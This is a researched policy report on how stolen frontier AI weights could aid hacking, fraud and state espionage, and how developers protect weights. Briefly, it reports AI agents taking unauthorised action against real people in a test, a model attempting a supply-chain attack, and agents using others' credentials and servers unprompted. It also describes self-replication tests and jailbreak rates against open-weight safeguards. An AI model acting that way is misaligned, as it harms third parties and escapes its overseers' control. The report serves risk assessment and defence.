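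Attacking at scale is harder. A thief with one rented server could run only a tiny fraction of the agents that OpenAI had launched before the Hugging Face break-in. A gang also needs computers to launch attacks from, and hosting companies and police can shut these down. If the stolen model runs on one server, seizing that server stops every attack, unless the gang has kept another copy of the model.

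The thief may also have trouble controlling the agents. AISI disclosed that during one of its cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. An agent that attacked a software supplier on its own initiative could expose a spy who was trying to read one ministry's email undetected.

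### The defenders' head start

A model that can find a flaw can also help fix it. Claude Opus 4.6 found the crashes that Anthropic used in its Firefox test, and the browser's maker, Mozilla, fixed the flaws in the next version. When Astra found two zero-days in Chrome's JavaScript engine during a test, OpenAI began reporting them to the engine's maintainers.

Defenders have the advantage of being able to read their own source code, whereas an attacker often has only the finished program. Anthropic's filters reflect this difference. They let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but block the same search in finished programs. Defenders can also test their systems openly for as long as they like. However, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and defenders have to repair flaws without breaking the system.

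Developers try to extend the defenders' lead by giving them the strongest models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to include more defenders. These arrangements depend on the developer controlling who can use the model, and a thief would bypass that control.

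Suppose defenders get a model five months before any attacker has its equal. They find flaws at a steady rate, and each fix takes two months to write and install. After five months, users would have fixes for the flaws found in the first three, or 60% of all those found. If a thief obtained the model after three months, users would have fixes for only 20% by then. If the theft happened within the first two months, they would have none. Real fixes do not arrive so evenly, but the example shows why an early theft does disproportionate damage. It leaves defenders less time to install fixes as well as less time to find flaws.

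Theft of an unreleased model would be worse still, because outside defenders might not have started preparing. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although it and other agencies added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If a company's model made such a discovery, someone with a copy of the model might repeat it before anyone had changed the encryption.

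Defenders' head start would be limited even without theft. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A thief also needs time to set up the model and search for flaws, while defenders continue to use the original with far more computing power. Defenders' greatest disadvantage might be not knowing about the theft. A developer that knew could immediately give more defenders access and tell software companies to fix flaws faster.

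Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its general release caused no catastrophe. Martin reported in September that newly reported flaws had reached record numbers without a proportionate rise in attacks. This is good evidence that a capable model does not bring disaster as soon as the public can use it. It is weaker evidence about stolen weights, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards. The attack figures would also exclude flaws that attackers have found but not yet used.

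### Hospitals, councils and infrastructure in Britain

Many British public services are more like AISI's weaker test networks than a well-defended ministry. WannaCry disrupted about a third of NHS hospital trusts in England in 2017 by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. In 2020, criminals attacked Hackney Council and encrypted data on at least 280,000 residents. The Information Commissioner's Office later criticised the council for failing to install updates everywhere and leaving an insecure password on an unused account.

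Such attacks can lead to deaths. In 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. King's College Hospital's trust later said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, had contributed to a patient's death. None of these attacks required a frontier model, but better models would make similar ones possible for people with less skill. AISI advises organisations to get the basics right by installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs.

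The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. In May 2025, it expected a growing divide between organisations that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not, and thought fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. AISI's results suggest that models became capable of such attacks sooner against small, weakly defended networks, but do not show whether they can succeed against well-defended ones.

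A stolen frontier model would mainly make attacks on a typical council more reliable. In ten attempts each at the cyber range The Last Ones, the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded once and Opus 5 succeeded eight times. If real councils were as vulnerable as the range, a gang using Opus 5 could expect about eight times as many successes as one making the same number of attempts with Kimi K3. Extra security staff would reduce the success of both models, probably by more than keeping any one model from the gang would.

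Power stations and waterworks are harder targets, because an attacker has to get through the office network and then operate unfamiliar industrial equipment without triggering its safety systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, and AISI drew no strong conclusion about how Opus 5 would do against real industrial systems. A state might also prefer to break in and wait before attacking. In February 2024 the NCSC joined American and other allied agencies in warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had hidden in some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Current models are poorly suited to staying hidden that long, but a state could use a stolen one to find a way in and then have its own hackers take over.

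## Illicit acquisition of money and computing power

Many people who break into networks want money. Illicit resource acquisition means obtaining money, credentials or computing power through crime, either for gain or to fund further operations. It also becomes a security problem when the proceeds pay for weapons, more attacks or the hardware to run a stolen model.

North Korea is the established example of a state that steals money by hacking. In March 2024 a UN panel of experts said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. One government told the panel that cybercrime paid for about 40% of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A monitoring team set up by 11 countries, including the UK, later estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January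 2024 and September 2025. Over half of that came from the exchange Bybit. The thieves tampered with wallet software from one of Bybit's suppliers, so that Bybit's staff approved a transfer without seeing what it would really do. There is no public evidence that the thieves needed a frontier model.

### Fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al., 2026) puts the cost of romance fraud in the UK at £106 million a year. The researchers, all from AISI, tested how much language models help with romance scams, identity theft and "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as an executive to get an employee to send money.

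For each crime they wrote sequences of 12 questions covering six stages, from planning and researching the target to avoiding detection and scaling up. Some sequences stated the criminal purpose openly. Others asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security talk. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, and another model graded the answers on two six-point scales:

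- Actionability: how ready the answer was to use in a crime. A refusal scored 1, generic advice 2 and ready-to-use material 4.
- Information access: how far the answer went beyond a web search. A refusal scored 1, the equivalent of basic search results 2 and detailed guidance with troubleshooting 4.

Most answers gave little help, with 88.5% scoring 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5% on information access. Only 5.6% contained ready-to-use material or better, compared with 22.5% for two "uncensored" open-weight models, which had extra fine-tuning to remove their refusals. An innocent pretext raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points, while the supposed criminal's technical skill made little difference.

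The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, concludes that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. That conclusion is too strong for stolen weights. A model that refuses scores 1 however capable it is, so the test could not show how much the stronger models would have helped without their refusals. Both uncensored models were small, with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. A stolen frontier model with its refusals removed would be both capable and compliant, and the study tested no such model.

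The results may also understate the help available to an ordinary criminal. The study used only simple jailbreaks and tested only text, although much of the reported AI fraud uses fake images and video. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The study had no comparison group using web search, so experts estimated what a search would have found.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram chatbot, marketed to romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered Claude as the model for emotionally intelligent replies, which helped scammers write convincingly in languages they did not speak well. The user count is evidence of demand, but Anthropic had no figures on whether the scammers took more money as a result.

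### Extortion with stolen data

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations that included healthcare providers, emergency services and a defence contractor. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Claude helped to break in, sorted the stolen files, analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic judged that one person had had the impact of a whole criminal team, but did not report whether any victim paid.

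Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes rapid attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

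People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned the data into money. Anthropic argues that AI makes each attack cheaper while the possible payoff stays much the same, so victims who were once barely worth attacking become profitable. For Britain, that would mean more extortion of small firms, charities and schools.

None of the hackers in the 2026 report is known to have used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Either the safeguards on those models stopped them or weaker models were good enough. If weaker models were enough, stolen frontier weights would help extortionists less than headlines about AI hacking suggest.

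### Theft from cryptocurrency systems

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in one can let a stranger withdraw other people's money, so researchers can measure a model's hacking skill by how much it could steal. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and had AI agents attack copies of them on simulated blockchains.

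Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of the models might have read about the older attacks during training, so the results are more informative for contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of those contracts, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

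The researchers had chosen contracts they knew to be vulnerable, so these figures do not show what a thief would earn. To estimate profit, they ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, somebody else used it to steal about $1,000.

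Costs have probably fallen considerably since then. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. A better model can also steal more money by exploiting the same flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, whereas Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for every other pool of money with the same weakness. This is some of the most direct evidence that a stolen frontier model could be worth more to a thief than a slightly weaker one. But the study left out attacks that rely on deceiving people or stealing secret keys, and North Korea's largest theft depended on deception.

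### Fraudulent employment

North Koreans who get jobs by fraud earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for their country's weapons programmes, according to FBI assessments that Anthropic cites. In September 2024 the UK Treasury's sanctions office warned that these workers were almost certainly targeting British firms.

Anthropic found North Korean operators who held engineering jobs but seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude. About 80% of their Claude use looked like the daily work of someone already employed. Previously, the regime had to train such workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could place. AI loosens that limit and may let one person hold several jobs at once. Anthropic did not estimate how many more workers the regime had placed or how much more income it had earned as a result.

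The requests are mostly ordinary programming questions, so a filter for harmful content would catch few of them. The developer instead has to recognise who is asking and close the account, which it could not do if the worker were using a private copy of the model.

### Hijacked accounts and computers

Criminals can also steal computing power. Companies that build products on a model use an API key, a kind of password that lets their software send requests to the model and identifies the account to bill. A criminal who steals the key can sell it or use it to run attacks, which appear under the victim's name.

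Anthropic found ShinyHunters affiliates using one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their credentials to sell to other resellers.

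A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated aim was to access an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. The case is unusually clear evidence that criminals want frontier models before release, although this criminal wanted to use the model and is not known to have sought its weights.

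Stealing an access key suits most criminals better than stealing model weights because it takes far less skill, although the key's owner will probably notice the bill eventually.

### Models that acquire resources by themselves

In all these crimes, a person decided to steal and used a model to help. A model acting alone would have to find the money or computers, pay its own costs and keep running without instructions. Qu, Zhao and colleagues call a system that could do this a "self-sovereign agent" in their 2026 paper *Self-Sovereign Agent*. A thief could start such an agent on stolen weights, and it might keep running after the thief's arrest.

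The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divided self-replication by AI models into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping control of those machines. It had 20 groups of tasks, many using simulated versions of real services. The best of the seven models tested had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. This is a generous standard, since a success rate of only 7% per attempt would meet it.

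The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model failed a simple identity check, which they could pass only by faking a selfie and a matching identity document. AISI expected models to pass such checks as image generators improved. Criminals have since found other ways round them. The hacker who targeted AI companies, for example, used bots to open verified accounts on cryptocurrency exchanges and tricked people into completing genuine checks on the hacker's behalf.

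On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. AISI still thought success in the real world was unlikely, because a model would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If each of the four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 13% (0.6⁴). Models also did worse than average on the later stages.

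Newer tests have combined some of the stages. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed models taking over deliberately vulnerable servers and setting up working copies there without further human help. The researchers supplied the goal, and the servers had no defences beyond the flawed software. Outside the laboratory, the closest case is the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials and servers without being told to, though not to make money.

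### Whether crime could pay for the server

If a gang stole the one-trillion-parameter model and rented one server with eight accelerators to run it, the server would cost $5,376 a week at an assumed $4 per accelerator per hour (8 × $4 × 168 hours). If the gang kept half of what it stole after paying money launderers and losing some funds to freezes, it would need to steal $10,752 a week to cover this cost. The table excludes the gang's other costs, including wages.

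| Crime | Assumed proceeds | What would cover the server |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $136 per victim | 80 victims a week |
| Exploiting new smart contracts | $1,847 per flaw | 6 flaws a week |
| Fraudulent employment | $100,000 a year per job | 6 jobs at once |
| Extortion | $75,000 per ransom | 1 ransom every 7 weeks |

Extortion covers the cost most easily, because one modest payment keeps the server running for weeks. The phishing campaign worked through earlier produced 59 victims per 100,000 emails, so reaching 80 victims a week would take about 136,000 emails. Smart contracts are the least reliable source, although they look easy in the table. The 2,849 contracts that Xiao and colleagues searched came from six months of launches on one blockchain, and exploiting the two flaws found would pay for less than three days of the server. Newer models would find more flaws, but rival thieves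 and the contracts' owners would also find more.

The operation can grow only if each server brings in more than its rent. If crimes run from one server brought in $16,128 a week, three times the rent, the gang would keep half of that, or one and a half times the rent. Reinvesting all of it would let the gang go from two servers to three within a week. But if hosting companies kept the rent and shut the servers down halfway through each week on average, the gang would recover only three quarters of its costs and the operation would shrink. Nobody has measured how much such a server could earn, and the takings per server would probably fall as the gang ran out of easy victims.

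Cashing out is often the hardest step. Banks and the larger cryptocurrency exchanges check identities, and anyone can trace payments on a public blockchain. Zhimin Qian, who ran a huge investment fraud in China, came under suspicion in Britain after trying to buy an expensive London house, and the Metropolitan Police seized 61,000 bitcoin. In 2021 US authorities recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid to extortionists. A gang could avoid some of this risk by renting computing power from a host that accepts cryptocurrency. It could also hijack a server instead of renting one, but few poorly defended servers have eight large accelerators.

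A ban by a hosting company only temporarily stops a gang that has another copy of the weights, because the gang can transfer one terabyte to a new server in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Each ban still costs the gang money and gives investigators another lead.

A state with North Korea's income could afford to run servers at a loss. Half the proceeds of the Bybit theft would rent about 2,700 such servers for a year, so its main difficulty would be hiding its identity from the companies that host them.

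## Whether theft adds danger when open-weight models are months behind

A gang or government that wants a capable model beyond its developer's control can download one for free. This is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise of the threat claim, that stolen weights add to what the thief already has. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can download open-weight models that are good enough for fraud and hacking.
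2. These models trail the best closed models by only a few months.
3. Anyone can remove their safeguards.
4. Someone who steals a closed model therefore gains a lead of only a few months, at the cost of an expensive and risky operation.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In a newsletter for the website Lawfare, Uren (2026) called the debate over restricting the model moot because free models were so close behind. By the same reasoning, the theft of Mythos Preview would have been a minor worry.

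### Capable models with weak safeguards

There is strong evidence that open-weight models are capable and easy to misuse. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agent tasks at roughly half the running cost. Its successor, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

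The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 more protection, which Baptista and Chen describe as systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs the model on their own server can leave out the screening and monitoring, and the trained refusals are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

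Fasano and colleagues published their work through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have had similar results with other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that training on a few dozen examples can undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering within minutes. A stolen model's refusals can also be removed, so refusals make little difference when comparing stolen models with open-weight ones.

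### How many months behind

The length of the gap is harder to establish. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared each open model's release date with that of the closed model it matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a gap of about four months. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a gap of about seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) made a similar comparison for GLM-5.3, using an index that combines several hacking tests.

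Raschka (2026) compared general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two older estimates of the gap in general ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared models using METR's data on the length of tasks they can complete.

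| Source | Date | Ability compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

One reason the estimates differ is that researchers measure the lag from different dates. Raschka counts back from the present, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November to 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch seems to do the same, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best" open model with closed models from six to seven months ago. Counting from its release in August, as AISI would, puts GLM-5.3 roughly four or five months behind. So the hacking gap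 has not necessarily widened since July, even though Epoch's figure looks higher than AISI's.

The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, because developers can tune their models to public tests and the answers can get into training data.

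A model that is close behind on average can also lack a crucial skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability at release, but UK AISI / CAISI found it far behind at hacking. They tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In the simulated company network The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

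Even a gap of a few months makes a substantial difference in ability. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lead lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. For hacking, AISI estimates that task length doubles every 4.7 months, so a model with a lead of four to seven months could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. At the top of that range, a stolen model could do a job that takes an expert a full working day, while an open-weight model could do one that takes about three hours.

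All these measurements cover past progress, but a thief's lead depends on how soon open models catch up in future. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether they would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had suggested in June that they might do so soon (Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi (2026)) reports that GLM-5.3 came close within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement, at least in Anthropic's tests of writing exploits. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because even a large jump gave the closed developers only a short lead in that skill.

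### What happened when Moonshot removed hacking material

If open-weight developers left dangerous abilities out of their models, stealing a closed model would give a thief something that no download could. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyber attacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

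| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and lost only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). This is probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the first stage, including large-scale training on long coding tasks. The material was also removed only after K3 had been trained, so the removal did not undo anything K3 had already learned.

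One company's restraint has little effect while others publish similar models. An attacker put off by Moonshot's cuts could download DeepSeek's model instead. Filtering may work better for dangerous biology than for hacking, because dangerous biology depends more on specialist knowledge and less on skills that every customer wants. A stolen closed model that still had this knowledge could therefore differ more from open models in biology than in hacking.

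### What an attacker can do with a few months

Attackers can use a lead very quickly. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users get the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out. For about $1,000 a version, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome both update weekly, so a thief with a six-month lead would have about 26 releases of each browser to attack.

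An attacker targeting Firefox would not have needed a stolen model, though, because GLM-5.3 is free. It also did not refuse when the researchers described the work as a security exercise. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, so the experiment was harder to set up than one might assume from the $1,000 figure.

Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Chrome and failed. Chrome is the world's most widely used browser, and the best closed models can already exploit many flaws in its engine, so it is a clearer example of what theft might add. The closed models' advantage may not last, because Ament and colleagues thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, might be better at this work than GLM-5.3.

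An early theft would also shorten the defenders' head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, the head start with Mythos Preview let defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

A public release, unlike a secret theft, gives defenders a date to prepare for. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But a public release also gives the weights to thousands of potential attackers, rather than the one who usually gets them in a secret theft, so the published model could easily do more harm in total, even with the warning.

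### Unreleased models and secret discoveries

Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief inside a developer's network could take a model that is still in testing. If the developer finished it three months before release, the thief's lead over open models would be three months longer than the public figures suggest. Outsiders can't measure the full gap because they don't know what unreleased models developers have.

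The hardest case for the sceptics is the unpublished discoveries about encryption that the NSA warned of in December. Leading AI companies have knowledge in this area that outsiders lack, and scores on general tests or hacking puzzles don't show whether an open-weight model could rediscover it. If the discoveries needed an unreleased model or a huge amount of computing, open-weight models might take much longer than a few months to reproduce them. But if the main obstacle was knowing where to look, the announcement itself may have helped others start.

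Secrets of this kind have lasted a long time. IBM researchers knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish the method until 1990. AI will probably shorten such delays, but even a short one could be damaging. A state that has recorded encrypted British government messages could decrypt them later, and changing the encryption now would not protect messages it already holds. Changing encryption is also slow. The NCSC's timetable for moving to quantum-resistant encryption runs to 2035.

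But a thief who wants a particular discovery may not need the model that made it. The method might fit in a few pages of notes, which would be much easier to steal. The weights would help a thief who could not find the notes or who wanted to look for further discoveries. Even with the weights, repeating the original search could take expert guidance and many attempts. The case is therefore a strong reason to protect unreleased models and research notes, but a weak reason to fear the theft of a model already on sale.

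### A fraud gang, a terrorist cell and a hostile state

A fraud gang would gain almost nothing from stealing a closed model, because its victims are ordinary people and poorly defended firms, and small free models already write adequate phishing emails. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that a private agent as capable as GLM-5.2 could transform many parts of the criminal economy at once. Open models are also cheaper to use. According to UK AISI, an attempt at a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but a gang with thousands of weak targets can accept more failures.

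The main exception is theft from cryptocurrency contracts, where whoever finds a flaw first takes the money. If a gang could get the weights, it could profit from even a small lead over rivals who use free models.

Few terrorist cells could steal a closed model's weights, but a cell can usually wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities, because its choice of target rarely depends on having the newest model. A cell that wanted something close to Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits would have had to wait only four months for GLM-5.3. Waiting would not help if open-weight developers permanently left out the ability the cell wanted, as they might with dangerous biology. A leaked closed model could then matter a great deal to a group that could not have stolen it.

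A hostile state has the most to gain from stealing weights. It attacks ministries and defence companies that fix known flaws quickly, so having the best model rather than a good one is more likely to decide whether it gets in. It also has hackers who can use a new model within weeks, and it can keep the theft quiet. But free tools are still useful against governments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents.

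A stolen American model would give Russia, Iran or North Korea most or all of its lead over open-weight models. China might gain less at first, because its own companies make many of the best open-weight models and may have better ones they have not released. But it has the engineers and computing power to train its own models on the stolen model's answers, and the American developer could not stop this by banning an account. The improvement in Chinese models could outlast the stolen model's lead, and would spread to everyone if a Chinese company published the improved model's weights.

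### When theft would matter most and least

The timing of a theft makes a large difference. Suppose open-weight models match a closed model's hacking ability six months after its release, and a thief needs one month to get the stolen copy working:

| Time of theft | Thief's lead over open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Three months before release | 8 months |
| On the day of release | 5 months |
| Three months after release | 2 months |
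| Six months after release | None |

If open models caught up in two months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in general ability, a model stolen on the day of its release would give the thief a lead of only one month. The thief would gain even less if an older model could already do the task, or if the developer noticed the theft at once and helped defenders fix the flaws the model could find.

Theft would matter much more if the supply of open-weight models slowed. Chip export rules could hold back the Chinese developers who make many of them, or those developers could decide to keep their best models closed. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios, before releasing it more widely. Theft also matters more when closed developers spend longer testing dangerous models before release. Each extra month of testing gives defenders more time, but also adds a month to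 the possible lead of anyone who steals the model when testing begins.

The sceptics also assume a single theft, after which open-weight models catch up with the stolen copy. A state with a spy inside a developer, or a hidden route into its servers, could steal each new model as the company finished it, so the state's newest copy would stay ahead of open-weight models.

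## Security levels and how far leading developers meet them

Whether a state could keep stealing new models depends on how well developers protect their weights. RAND's 2024 study grades this protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3, for example, should stop most attacks by an OC3 group such as a leading criminal gang. OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3 on the available evidence, which would leave their weights exposed to a determined intelligence service.

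### What each level requires

A level describes the protection around particular weights, so a company could keep its newest model at SL4 and an old one at SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Prompt software updates, a second login check, basic limits on who can open which files |
| SL2 | Lone professionals who attack whatever looks easy (OC2) | Encryption of stored weights, company-managed laptops, activity logs, regular tests by outside hackers |
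| SL3 | Criminal gangs and single insiders (OC3) | A few central, closely monitored copies of the weights; fewer people with access; approval by two people; interfaces that resist copying; a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by capable intelligence services (OC4) | Isolation of the weights from other networks, stricter vetting, guarded server rooms with inspection of devices, close scrutiny of suppliers |
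| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Completely isolated networks for training and research, purpose-built secure hardware, protection against eavesdropping on stray signals |

RAND's own lists are much longer, and some of these measures appear in a weaker form at lower levels. RAND considers an SL4 system likely to stop most of the attacks in its class, but says an SL5 system only "could plausibly" do the same.

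Many SL3 measures are meant to reduce the number of people the developer has to trust. Suppose each employee who can copy the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being willing to steal them. With 1,000 such employees, the chance that at least one is willing is 63%. With 50, it is 5%. If copying also takes two people's approval, a theft needs at least two willing people among the 50, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. These figures assume that employees become willing independently of one another, so the real risk would be higher if a foreign agency set out to recruit a pair.

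Developers can restrict access to a model's weights because few jobs require the file itself. Customers need only the model's answers, as do researchers testing its behaviour. RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let people use the weights without being able to copy them. Engineers who fine-tune the model or study its inner workings need closer access, which is harder to make secure.

### Why SL4 is so much harder than SL3

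An OC4 operation has ten times the people and budget of an OC3 operation, plus the powers of a state. A developer at SL3 can mostly assume that nobody tampered with its chips before they arrived or tapped its cables, but at SL4 it has to plan for both threats. Strengthening the SL3 measures helps only so much, because a state can bypass them. For example, even an excellent login system can't protect against a malicious component already inside the server.

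The developer also has to stop nearly every attempt, because a state can keep trying. If a state makes 20 independent attempts a year, the defences can let through only about one attempt in 190 to keep the yearly chance of theft to 10%.

Isolating the weights would block many of these attacks, but a commercial model has to be constantly available to customers over the internet, which RAND counts among the main constraints on isolation. The developer therefore needs a connection that lets out the model's answers but not its weights. Two ways to build one are egress limits, which cap the data leaving a system, and confidential computing, which protects the weights while the chips are using them.

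Some security measures take years to put in place, however much a company spends. A developer can issue staff with physical login keys within weeks, but it can't add security features to a chip after the manufacturer has finished the design, or easily turn an ordinary data centre into one that leaks no signals.

### The first draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 in outline, and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn that outline into detailed rules. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drew up version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but state that this does not imply endorsement.

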